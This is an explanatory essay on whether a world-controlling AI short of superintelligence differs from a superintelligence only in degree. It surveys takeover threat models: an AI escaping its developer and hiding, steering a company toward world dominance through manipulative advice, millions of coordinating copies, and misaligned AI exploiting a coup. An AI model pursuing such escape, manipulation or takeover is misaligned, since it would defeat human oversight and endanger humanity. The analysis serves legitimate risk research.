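# From a world-controlling AI to superintelligence: is the difference one of degree?

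## The two stages and the claim that they differ in degree

An AI could in principle take lasting control of the world while still falling well short of superintelligence, an intellect far beyond any human one. Such an AI could be called a "sub-superintelligent singleton", though this is a description, not an established term. A singleton is, roughly, a single agency at the top of the world order. Writers on the future of AI usually picture the singleton and the superintelligence arriving together. If they can arrive separately, one view is that an AI that already rules the world differs from a superintelligence only in how much cognitive ability it has, so it would become one simply by getting smarter.

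Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who have long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, tell a fictional story about an AI named Sable in the middle part of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. SuperSummary's study guide to the book outlines the story. A company called Galvanic trains Sable, which slips out of the company's control, spreads, and ends up running much of the world's machinery while a shrinking human population works alongside it. At this stage, Sable is not yet superintelligent. Early on, it tries to improve itself but gives up because it isn't intelligent enough to redesign its own mind while keeping its goals intact. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable comes to fully understand its own workings. It writes a more capable version of itself, uses the added intelligence to do the same again, and rapidly becomes superintelligent.

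Yudkowsky and Soares chose that order of events. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they explain that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and that an easy jump to superintelligence would have been "entirely plausible". They offer the plot details as illustration, so the story isn't evidence that events would unfold this way. But in the story, Sable controls the world for some time before it becomes superintelligent. Suppose that during that time Sable is only somewhat more capable than the best humans.

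### Power and cognition

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It can also exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. These powers have to hold against everyone within reach, so a world government on Earth would not count if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were close enough to challenge it.

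Under this definition, a singleton could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship as well as a machine. Bostrom also allows for a moral code that enforces itself. If the code requires its followers to give one another preferential treatment, then once enough people follow it and can monitor compliance well enough, everyone else has a selfish reason to join. If the code is also detailed enough to coordinate what the whole world does, the code and its followers together amount to a singleton. A singleton could also contain an enormous variety of people pursuing their own goals, as a liberal state does. According to Bostrom, all these arrangements can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races.

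Bostrom also lists a friendly superintelligent machine, but it would be a singleton only if it were so powerful that no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. So he does not treat superintelligence as enough for a singleton, and the world republic suggests that it isn't necessary either.

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Other writers set the threshold differently, but they also define superintelligence by cognitive ability rather than by power over the world. A superintelligence could therefore run on an isolated computer that its owners can switch off, or exist alongside a dozen equals. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a much lower level of ability, and here means a system about as capable as a single human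 on most cognitive tasks.

A decisive strategic advantage would let an agent turn its ability into control of the world. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, cites Bostrom's definition of it as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable complete world domination". An agent could hold this advantage for a while before using it to become a singleton. Koichi Takahashi, a researcher at the Japanese institute RIKEN, prefers a stricter test, on which the agent must have effective countermeasures against every possible move by its opponents. An agent might be able to win a contest for the world without being able to counter everything its opponents could try, so Takahashi's version is closer to the singleton's power to fend off all threats.

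Decisive strategic advantage also describes power. Bostrom's 2005 note mentions two breakthroughs that might give one agency a decisive lead, which it could use to stop others from catching up. One is artificial intelligence. The other is molecular nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and machines at the scale of molecules, and a lead in that field doesn't measure how well the leader thinks.

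The phrase "sub-superintelligent singleton" therefore contains no contradiction, but the literature is divided on whether such an agent could exist. Takahashi's "singleton scenario" assumes superintelligence, although he calls it a crucial question what level of cognitive ability a decisive strategic advantage requires. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that even "merely human-level" AI could defeat humanity if it came to rival civilisation in numbers and resources.

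### Earlier accounts of a stage in between

The idea that superhuman minds come in stages is older than most of this vocabulary. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge split them into two types. He used "weak superhumanity" for a mind equivalent to a human one but faster. To consider whether people could keep such a mind locked up, he imagined a person confined to a house, with limited data access to the outside, whose masters think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for the masters. Vinge had little doubt that within some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to free the prisoner. On this picture, speed alone gives a mind some power over its keepers, though far less than it would need to control the world.

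Vinge thought "strong superhumanity" would involve more than running a mind faster. He could not say precisely what it would be like, but he thought the difference "appears to be profound". He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of dog life, would arrive at any human insight. He evidently doubted it, but allowed that a dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it first.

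Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, drew the lines more exactly. The philosopher David Chalmers uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human. His "AI++", which he equates with superintelligence, is far beyond human level: "say", he writes, at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Let I(x) stand for the intelligence of a system x, h for the most intelligent human and m for a mouse. If distance means a simple difference in score, the definitions become:

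- AI+: I(x) > I(h)
- AI++: I(x) − I(h) ≥ I(h) − I(m)

An AI like the hypothetical Sable meets the condition for AI+ but not the one for AI++. Chalmers uses the two levels to argue that AI+ would soon lead to AI++. Both levels presuppose that intelligence is a real property and that one system can have more of it than another. Chalmers calls this a simplifying assumption and grants that someone might reject it. He also measures intelligence only by behaviour and dispositions to behave, which sets aside questions about machine consciousness.

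Vinge and Chalmers define their stages differently. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate, so a gain in speed alone is not a gain in intelligence. An average human mind running a million times faster would be weakly superhuman for Vinge, who counts that as a form of superintelligence. For Chalmers it would be only AI, below even AI+. The phrase "somewhat abler than the best humans" is therefore ambiguous, because an AI might be ahead of people by thinking faster, thinking better, or both.

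*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) sorts AI systems into narrow, young and mature. Narrow AI covers existing systems that play games or drive cars, and their near successors. Young AI is more capable than most humans but not yet superintelligent. This stage begins with the earliest self-improvement, probably with human help. The AI then turns against its creators, and finally escapes and hides until it has the power to take over the Earth. Mature AI starts with the singleton and eventually includes an AI that spreads through the galaxy. Turchin and Denkenberger present the young stage as the new element in their scheme, since earlier discussion had tended to jump from today's software to an all-powerful machine.

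The criterion that separates the stages changes, however. Ability separates narrow AI from young AI, but control of the planet separates young AI from mature AI, since the singleton is AI "after takeover of Earth". The table therefore has no row for Sable in its years of rule, when it has the ability of a young AI and the position of a singleton. The omission follows from the baseline scenario, which Turchin and Denkenberger take from Bostrom and Yudkowsky. In that scenario, an AI crosses a threshold of self-improvement, quickly outperforms its rivals by many orders of magnitude, and becomes a singleton as a result, so it stops being young long before it rules.

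Turchin and Denkenberger give more detail in their text than in their table. They describe a young AI that secures world domination by threatening humanity with extinction. They also discuss an AI that gains a decisive strategic advantage without extensive self-improvement, an idea they credit to Kaj Sotala and others. They caution that this advantage would not be overwhelming compared with a superintelligence's and might require a physical war. They also mention the "AI Nanny" that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed in 2012, a mildly superhuman system with surveillance powers that would guard humanity against its most dangerous technologies. If it worked as planned, it would be close to a sub-superintelligent singleton that people had built on purpose.

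A ruling AI of this kind would also differ from a young one in its circumstances. Turchin and Denkenberger give young AI two main properties. Its abilities are limited compared with what they will be later, and it is under strong time pressure because its owners may switch it off or a rival AI may overtake it. A sub-superintelligent singleton is still limited, but most of the time pressure is gone because it can, by definition, fend off every threat to its position. It could therefore wait when a young AI in hiding could not.

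### Three theses

The claim that such an agent differs from a superintelligence only in degree is about how well the two think, not about the factories, weapons or computers they control. It combines three theses that people can, to some extent, accept or reject separately.

1. The ordering thesis: cognitive ability can be ordered on a scale, so that of any two systems one has more of it than the other, or they have the same amount.
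2. The no-break thesis: sub-superintelligent rule and superintelligence occupy two regions of that scale, with no natural break between them.
3. The passage thesis: repeated improvement carries a system from the lower region to the upper one.

The ordering thesis would fail if systems had strengths that no common measure could compare. One AI might be better at proving theorems and another at reading people, with no fact about which is more intelligent overall. Chalmers needs more than a ranking, because the claim that a system is as far beyond the best human as that human is beyond a mouse compares distances on a scale, and a ranking doesn't include distances. A ranking would still be enough to say that a superintelligence has more cognitive ability than Sable had while it ruled.

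The no-break thesis depends on the ordering thesis, because regions need a scale to lie on, but the ordering thesis can be true without the no-break thesis. Temperature, for example, puts every state of water in order, yet there is a break at the freezing point. Someone could likewise agree that a superintelligence ranks above the best humans and above Sable, but insist that a new kind of thinking begins somewhere on the way up. Vinge's accelerated dog gives a reason to suspect such breaks, at least if the added ability is only speed.

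The passage thesis is about what would happen to an agent, while the other two are about how the stages relate. It leaves open whether the agent would move through every level in between or skip some. It could be false even if the other two are true, because a ruling AI might not want to change itself, or might want to and be unable. Sable went three years without finding a safe way to redesign its own mind, and it might never have found one even if there were a smooth scale of levels above its own.

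## Whether an agent could rule the world without being superintelligent

The difference between a world-controlling AI and a superintelligence can be one of degree only if an AI can control the world without already being superintelligent. The story of Sable assumes this is possible. Whether that is realistic depends on how far an AI could rely on advantages other than thinking better than everyone else to take over the world.

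### Four combinations of power and ability

An agent could have a singleton's power and a superintelligence's ability, or neither, or either one alone:

| | Not superintelligent | Superintelligent |
|---|---|---|
| **Not a singleton** | Any present-day government or AI system | A superintelligence on an isolated computer that its owners can switch off |
| **Singleton** | A democratic world republic, or Sable during its years of rule | A "transcending upload" that dominates the world |

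The last example, the transcending upload, comes from Bostrom. It is a biological mind copied onto a computer and enhanced until it is superintelligent. It becomes a singleton only if it also achieves world domination.

Only the top left box has ever had a real example. An AI might not be able to gain power the way the world republic would. Bostrom thinks broad support for a singleton could develop gradually if the world needed one to solve its coordination problems, and that a catastrophic war could speed this up. People might never knowingly give a machine that kind of support. If they didn't, an AI would have to gain control against their wishes, or through many small decisions whose combined effect nobody intended.

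### Why modest ability might be enough

The argument that superintelligence isn't necessary has three premises:

1. Control depends on an agent's advantage over everyone who could stop it, rather than on its absolute level of ability.
2. Numbers, speed, coordination, resources, human allies or a single exceptional skill can provide such an advantage, as well as broad intelligence.
3. An AI at or slightly above human level could have enough of these.

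According to the EA Forum wiki entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. An AI would therefore find it easier to overpower a world without other AI systems than one whose governments and companies already ran systems almost as good.

History gives some support to the second premise. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, looks at the conquerors of the Aztec and Inca empires and at Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. All three started with a tiny fraction of the world's resources and knew very little about the places they attacked. Kokotajlo judges their technology and cunning "better but not that much better" than their opponents'. He also says that he is not a historian and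 that the cases prove nothing about AI. None of the three men came close to ruling the world, and smallpox, which had nothing to do with Spanish skill, did much of the damage in the Americas. But most of Cortés's army was made up of native allies, and alliances are one of the advantages the argument relies on.

Kaj Sotala, in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, applies the second premise to AI. He observes that people worry about superintelligence because it is assumed to have the cognitive abilities needed for a takeover, so he asks about an AI that has only those abilities. He calls them "crucial capabilities", and his examples include cyberwarfare and social manipulation. How good an AI would need to be at any of them depends on the strength of the world's defences. According to the publisher's summary of *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic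 AI Risk*, the book chapter behind the post, these capabilities could emerge anywhere between near-term narrow AI and full superintelligence.

Sotala also describes four routes to a decisive advantage in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*:

- **Hardware overhang.** Computers become powerful enough for general intelligence before anyone knows how to program it. When someone finds the right algorithm, cheap hardware is already available to run thousands or millions of AIs.
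- **Speed explosion.** AIs design faster hardware, run on it, and so need less time to design the next generation. The process continues until it reaches physical limits, and it goes slowly for as long as manufacturing depends on people.
- **Intelligence explosion.** An AI designs a qualitatively smarter AI, which does the same in turn.
- **Gradual shift of power.** Companies and governments hand over one task after another because machines do the work more cheaply or better, until AI systems run large parts of society.

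Of these, only the intelligence explosion requires the AI to become qualitatively smarter. Sotala stresses that the routes can combine. An AI that had gradually acquired much power might later find a way to make itself far more powerful. Events in Sable's story follow roughly this order.

One of Sotala's example scenarios is very close to a sub-superintelligent singleton. Google starts following an AI's advice on strategy and product launches, and the advice is good enough to make the company much more powerful. The AI nudges Google into increasingly questionable decisions, but by then the company is too strong for society to stop. Google becomes the dominant world power, while the AI officially remains an adviser. Sotala classes this as a decisive strategic advantage gained through crucial capabilities, by an AI that is "confined but effectively in control". He offers it as an illustration,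 without a probability, but it shows how an AI might use an institution's existing power without building its own.

However, many of the dangers of modest AI fall short of world control. Sotala defines a major strategic advantage as one "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society", where a catastrophe means serious harm on a global scale and at least ten million deaths. He points out that this doesn't take superhuman intelligence, since whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war. But starting a world war doesn't require the ability to rule the world afterwards. An AI that destroyed much of civilisation and itself in the same attack would have had a major advantage but never a decisive one. Evidence that a fairly limited AI could cause a disaster is therefore only weak evidence that it could become a singleton.

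### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky's 2022 argument on Cold Takes supports the third premise with some arithmetic. He supposes that around 2036 someone builds an AI able to do more or less anything that a person working remotely from a computer can do. Training such a system, which means developing it in the first place, takes far more computing power than running it. Let C be the total computation used for training and c the computation needed to run one copy for a year. The same amount of computation would then run N copies for a year, where

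N = C / c

Using figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky estimates that there would be several hundred million copies. That is over a thousand times the number of people who work at Intel or Google and over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves. But it is only about 5–10% of the world's working-age population, so the AIs wouldn't rival humanity at first. Karnofsky expects them to catch up by earning money to buy or rent more hardware and by finding ways to run more copies on the hardware they have. He thinks they could quickly number in the billions and have an economy at least as large as the human one.

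The result depends heavily on the two estimates. If running a copy took ten times as much computation as Karnofsky assumes, N would be ten times smaller. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, which offers "very much a non-specialist view", also questions the growth that follows, because it isn't clear that anyone would know how to manage hundreds of millions of new workers arriving within about a year, or that they would be broadly useful outside sectors suited to knowledge work. It still treats Karnofsky's conclusion as plausible and suggests that the conclusion doesn't need such large numbers.

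Coordination seems to me the harder assumption to grant, or at least the one the argument depends on most. Karnofsky stipulates at the start that the AIs work together against humans, because he wants to know what would happen if they did. Without that stipulation, hundreds of millions of AIs might split into factions or work for their various owners. To form a singleton, they would have to act as one agency at the highest level. That might be easier for copies of one system than for hundreds of millions of people, but having the same origin doesn't guarantee it.

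An AI workforce could also produce an advantage more slowly. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), AIs that only replace human workers could give their developer a large economic lead without becoming more capable, and the developer might turn this lead into stable control. The same work lists the level of intelligence needed for a decisive strategic advantage as an open research question. The third premise remains open. Nobody has shown that an AI near human level could gain enough of an advantage, but there are several ways it might.

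### When people use AI to seize power

An ambitious group of people could also supply some of what an AI lacked. Even a dictator needs officials to administer the state and supporters to prevent uprisings. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a dictator would no longer depend on that coalition if AI that followed the dictator's commands could perform the key functions of the state. An attempt to seize an automated military could come from a foreign enemy, people at the companies that built it, or leaders already in office (a self-coup).

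AI systems playing this part would need to be reliable, obedient and able to do the work of officials and soldiers, but they wouldn't need to outthink humanity. Turchin and Denkenberger go further and list a decisive strategic advantage gained through narrow AI among their risks. They group it with the dangers from people who knowingly take risks for their own benefit. In such a case, those people would supply the general judgement, and the AI would be extremely good at one thing.

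A coup in one country would still leave every other country outside the group's control. If the AI kept obeying, the human group would be the ruler, no matter how much of the work its machines did. If the group ruled the whole world, it and its machines would together be a singleton without superintelligence, but no AI would be in charge.

That could change after the coup. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a post about small groups using AI to seize power, thinks a coup attempt would make it very easy for misaligned AI systems, whose goals differ from those their developers intended, to seize power for themselves. The people behind the coup would have to trust the AI, and they couldn't easily use other people to control it. An AI might then take over a position it could never have won alone. This is a commenter's argument rather than a finding, but it's plausible, because a group that had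 removed every human check on its power would have few people left to oversee its AI.

### Resistance and close rivals

Governments and companies would presumably fight back against any of this, and many would have AI systems of their own. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, uses the term "replacement doctrine" for a family of expert views on which AI takes over many human tasks but never produces military technology that lets one actor prevail over all the others.

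Under their "dominance doctrine", by contrast, even a small lead keeps growing once AI systems do most AI research, until the leader can easily neutralise everyone else's defences. But this doesn't help the case for a singleton that isn't superintelligent. If the lead grows because each AI builds a smarter one, the leader would probably reach superintelligence before it ruled the world, and the doctrine is itself about the first actor to develop superintelligence. An AI would need some other way to overcome its rivals if it were to rule before then.

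Karnofsky thinks a balance of power between companies and countries would be little help if their AIs were willing to side with one another against humans. He expects some warning signs, but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can go quickly from not fighting to fighting once they see a chance to succeed together. He also accepts that humans could try to shut down the servers, and that this would make things harder for the AIs. His argument depends on coordination between AIs that different organisations built for different purposes. If the AIs don't coordinate, the balance of power remains an obstacle.

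Close rivals might also push an AI to act early. Sotala imagines two AIs that could each gain a decisive advantage if they prepared for long enough. The longer either one waits, the more likely the other is to move first, so each has a reason to act when its overall chance of success is highest, even if that chance is slim. Competition therefore makes the first attempt more likely to come from an AI well short of superintelligence, and more likely to fail. Several failed attempts could do enormous damage without leaving any AI in control of the world.

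How long AIs stay near human level matters too. A commenter on *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of superintelligence, argues that if AIs about as good as people at a broad range of skills exist for several years before wildly superhuman ones, the stronger systems will arrive in a crucially different world. Defenders would have had time to put the human-level AIs to work. This would be an even greater problem for an AI only slightly above human level, since its opponents would have machines nearly as capable as it is.

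In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Kokotajlo assumed that AI would change the world like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster, and estimated a more than 30% chance that a single project or AI could still gain a decisive strategic advantage. He later wrote that his original argument "made a big mistake", so the estimate shouldn't carry much weight.

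Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, takes a more concrete approach and compares actual systems with a list of capabilities that a takeover might require. Large language models are AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and produce text in response to requests. The list has six capabilities: increasing one's own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A seventh item covers dangerous goals. Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, combines them in a deliberately simple model:

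R = P_T(C1, …, C6) × P_K(C7)

R is the risk of a takeover catastrophe, P_T is the probability that the AI can take over, given its six capabilities, and P_K is the probability that a catastrophic takeover follows if it can, given its goals. Baum found that the language models of mid-2024 had some of each capability but overall fell well short of what a takeover would require, especially in planning. We can't infer from this what later models can do.

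The structure of the analysis has aged better. Baum deliberately avoids the concepts of AGI and superintelligence because he wants to know what a takeover requires rather than which cognitive milestones a system has passed. He warns that his six capabilities may be neither necessary nor sufficient. He also thinks self-improvement may be particularly important when a single system takes over rapidly. If he's right, this counts against a long intermediate stage, because an AI that improves itself throughout a rapid takeover might well be superintelligent by the end. In his other main scenario, humans gradually entrust the economy to many connected AI systems until people are no longer necessary. A ruler of modest ability is more plausible in that scenario, but the connected systems would have to act as a single agency to count as a singleton.

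### Taking power and keeping it

Seizing power can be much easier than keeping it, and a singleton has to be able to do both. An AI might win one confrontation through surprise and then lose the next. The EA Forum entry similarly suggests that, for a decisive strategic advantage, domination may be much harder than destruction, and may require that no existing or future attack could succeed.

Karnofsky suggests that AIs with a protected base could gather enough weapons and human allies to make people hesitate to attack, as many relatively small countries do today. Such a base might survive for decades, but at that point the AIs would not rule the world any more than those countries do.

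The same gap appears in work on the concentration of power. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), concentrated power alone does not establish permanent disempowerment. An account of it must also explain why the available ways to correct the situation would fail. Against a ruling AI, those might include sabotage, strikes, or a new AI built in secret. The new AI would be the greatest threat to a ruler that wasn't superintelligent, because it could be smarter than the ruler without being very far above human level.

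Bostrom gives some reasons to think a singleton could nevertheless last. If one state stagnates today, others may overtake it, invade it or take in its emigrants, and their success can inspire reform. A singleton faces none of these pressures, since there are no other states. It could also use surveillance and other security technologies to prevent internal challenges. Bostrom suggests that a singleton might become "perpetually stable" as a result, but he notes that some technologies, such as cryptography, could make centralised control harder. AI officials and soldiers would strengthen the ruler further, because it would no longer depend on human supporters.

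These replies mostly show that keeping power becomes easier once the rivals are gone. They don't show how a ruler of limited ability gets through the early period, when people still have weapons and computers and remember how to use them. Amadori and colleagues raise a related doubt about whether a state that won an AI race would stay internally stable, because whoever controlled the AI could overturn its government. An AI ruler made up of many copies might face a similar problem if some copies stopped cooperating.

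The standard is demanding, but it doesn't require certainty about the distant future. Bostrom presents perpetual stability as a possible result of being a singleton, not as part of the definition. An AI could therefore be a singleton for three years if it could defeat every threat during that time. It would not qualify if it survived only because nobody happened to attack.

### Whether a takeover would prove superintelligence

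An AI that defeated every government on Earth would have outplanned them all. Someone might conclude that this would make it a superintelligence, and that no AI could be a singleton without being superintelligent.

An AI might be able to take over the world without being superintelligent, because a superintelligence has to excel in virtually every domain, while a takeover might require only a few. An AI that was brilliant at strategy and persuasion but ordinary at mathematics and poor at designing experiments might still succeed, especially if it had millions of copies or people had given it control of an army. According to *The Problem*, we should expect weak AIs to have "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills". The essay also gives reasons to doubt that AI would stay near the level of the best human scientists for long, but an AI that could take over without being superintelligent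 might still exist during that brief period.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes superintelligence from the ability to take over the world. He writes that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage and would then be in a position to form a singleton. If superintelligence simply meant the ability to take over, the first one would have that advantage by definition.

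Defining superintelligence as the ability to take over the world would make it depend on how well others could resist. If an AI could take over this year but not next year because governments had improved their defences, it would stop being superintelligent without any change in how it thinks. Superintelligence would then be a kind of power, and the original question about cognitive ability would still need an answer.

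The objection does have some force as a point about evidence, but how much ability we should infer from a takeover depends on what the AI started with. If an AI began with one computer and no allies and defeated an alert, united world, it would be hard to believe that it was only slightly cleverer than a person. If it began with hundreds of millions of copies, or inherited a dictator's automated state, its success would be much weaker evidence that it was far cleverer than a person.

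A takeover could also require broader abilities than it first appears. Baum's six capabilities come from Bostrom's list of "cognitive superpowers". A summary of Bostrom's chapter, *Superintelligence 8*, explains that an agent has such a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. An AI with all six would be superintelligent on almost any reasonable definition. If a takeover required all six at that level, the objection would be nearly right in practice, though the concepts would remain distinct. The case for a sub-superintelligent singleton therefore depends on a takeover requiring fewer of these capabilities, or requiring them at a lower level.

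The answer also depends partly on whether we count many copies of an AI as one agent. A single copy might be no cleverer than a good engineer, while a million copies together outperform every human institution. An AI that ruled with human workers, as Sable does, could leave many tasks to them. Without people, it would have to do almost everything that keeps a civilisation running, from maintaining power stations to treating any animals it wanted to keep. It would then need much of the breadth in Bostrom's definition, but it could be competent in every domain without greatly exceeding humans in nearly all of them, as the definition requires.

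## Whether greater intelligence is a difference of degree or of kind

An AI that ruled the world while only matching people in most domains would still be far from superintelligent. To become superintelligent, it would need more of the abilities it already has if the difference is one of degree, or something new if the difference is one of kind.

Two minds differ in degree when they have the same abilities but one works faster, remembers more or makes fewer mistakes. They differ in kind when one has an ability that the other would still lack with more speed, more memory or a million copies of itself. A slow reader differs from a fast one in degree, because both can finish the book given enough time. A person who can't tell red from green differs in kind from one who can, at least in this respect, because looking for longer doesn't help. Vinge doubts that any amount of speed would give a dog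 a human insight. If he is right, even a sped-up dog would differ from us in kind.

### A score for every possible mind

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter make the most developed formal case for a difference of degree. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they propose a single score for every possible agent. On each turn, the agent acts and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one example, somebody tosses two coins each turn, and the player guesses how many will land heads and keeps both coins if the guess is correct. Always guessing one is the best policy if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, a good player eventually notices and changes the guess.

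The score adds up how well the agent does in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence.

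They then rank some simple agents. One that acts at random scores near the bottom. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores very low, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A basic learner, which keeps a table of the actions that earned rewards after each observation, beats both. An agent whose table goes back one more turn scores higher, and one that also plans two rewards ahead scores higher still. AIXI ranks highest. It is an idealised agent that treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about its situation, gives simpler hypotheses more credence, updates on what it observes, and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K.

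*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, applies this picture to superintelligence. It places human-level AI and superintelligence on one continuum, with AIXI as the endpoint that real systems can only approach from below. In support, it cites algorithms that approximate AIXI and always improve with more computing power, although the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains.

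Nobody has placed a real system on this continuum. Genewein and colleagues call their use of the score "not literal". Legg and Veness (2011) explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a program can get closer and closer to the true score but never finish calculating it, which makes a practical test hard to build. Even the position of humans is unclear. Legg and Hutter wonder whether people would score very highly compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the brain specialises in processing input from the human senses.

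Placing minds on a single scale also doesn't show that they have the same abilities. In another of Legg and Hutter's environments, the agent earns a reward whenever it does the opposite of what it did on the previous turn. The basic learner can't learn this, however fast it runs, because its table has no record of its last action, but the agent with the longer table can. Another environment resembles a playground slide, where an agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward or climb for none and collect a bigger one on the way down. Over the same two turns, climbing yields more than five times as much reward as resting, but only the agent that plans ahead will climb on purpose. These are differences of kind by the test above, but they appear on the scale as slightly higher scores. So the ordering thesis, that minds have more or less ability on a common scale, could be true even if the no-break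 thesis is false.

### How the weights decide the ranking

Even the ordering depends on a choice. Suppose that there are only three environments, and that two agents earn these rewards:

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| **Agent B** | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

If the environments have complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits, their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and B is clearly ahead:

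- A: 0.8/2 + 0.4/4 + 0.2/8 = 0.525
- B: 0.7/2 + 0.7/4 + 0.6/8 = 0.600

But the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. On another machine, the shortest programs for the second and third environments might both take 4 bits. The weights become 1/2, 1/16 and 1/16, and now A is narrowly ahead:

- A: 0.8/2 + 0.4/16 + 0.2/16 ≈ 0.438
- B: 0.7/2 + 0.7/16 + 0.6/16 ≈ 0.431

Neither agent has changed. A is better by 0.1 in the first environment, while B is better by 0.3 in the second and 0.4 in the third. A therefore leads whenever 0.1 times the first weight exceeds 0.3 times the second plus 0.4 times the third. Both agents are scored on a continuous scale of intelligence, but which of them is more intelligent depends on the weights.

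This problem is general. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that some choices of machine give even AIXI a score near the minimum. They take AIXI's first action and give nearly all the weight to an environment where that action brings zero reward forever and any other first action brings full reward forever. AIXI then scores close to 0, while every agent that takes a different first action scores close to 1. They also prove that any computable agent can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under some choice of weights, so even an agent that does nothing can be almost maximally intelligent by this measure.

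No one would pick such a machine in good faith, and Leike and Hutter call the machines behind their results unnatural, but nobody has found a principled way to say which machines are natural. Legg and Hutter had already accepted in 2007 that a change of machine could change the ranking. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple, which may well be right, but they didn't prove it.

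The preference for simplicity is also open to doubt. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost completely on its performance in those at or below 100. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of text. An environment that contained a world economy would presumably need far more, so the skills that matter for running one would barely affect the score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance in decision-making but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without that appeal, these weights are no better justified than many others.

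The weights given to environments can leave gaps in the scale. Leike and Hutter describe an environment in which the first action leads either to full reward forever or to none. If this environment carries 99.9% of the weight, every agent scores above 0.999 or below 0.001. Leike and Hutter consider only agents that never act at random, but Legg and Hutter also allow agents that do. An agent that tossed a coin for its first action would score about one half. This closes the gap in the scores, but the agent would do either very well or very badly depending on the toss, so it is hardly a mind halfway between a high scorer and a low one.

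### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter for reasons other than speed.

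Speed fits the definition of a difference in degree almost perfectly. The number of minds mostly does too, although a large group needs good organisation to achieve more than its members could separately. Many of the advantages Genewein and colleagues expect digital minds to have are of these types, such as faster thinking, larger working memory and exact copying. They leave open whether reaching superintelligence will take only more of the same or a qualitative change in how AI works.

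The Legg-Hutter score does not measure speed of thought. The agent and the environment take turns, and the agent can take as long as it needs on each turn, so a human mind running a million times faster would get the same score. Legg and Hutter leave out efficiency deliberately. They argue that a rat with human-level abilities wouldn't be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. The formal case for a difference of degree therefore omits speed, the gain that is most obviously one of degree.

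The case for a difference of kind begins with the quality of intelligence. Bostrom points to people who have a specific deficit but no general one, such as those who can't recognise a simple tune but reason perfectly well about everything else. Such deficits suggest that the missing talents need special circuitry, and that general brainpower can't make up for its absence. If so, there may be other talents for which no human has the circuitry. We wouldn't notice that we lacked them, just as a population in which nobody had an ear for music wouldn't notice that it was missing anything. This is a good reason to think that such talents are possible, but not that any of them would be important. A mind could gain several without becoming much more capable overall.

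Bostrom also thinks that each of the three forms could eventually build the other two. A ruler whose only advantage is speed could then use its extra thinking time to design a mind of higher quality. So the ruler might differ in kind from a superintelligence and still be able to create one.

### The dispute over human and animal minds

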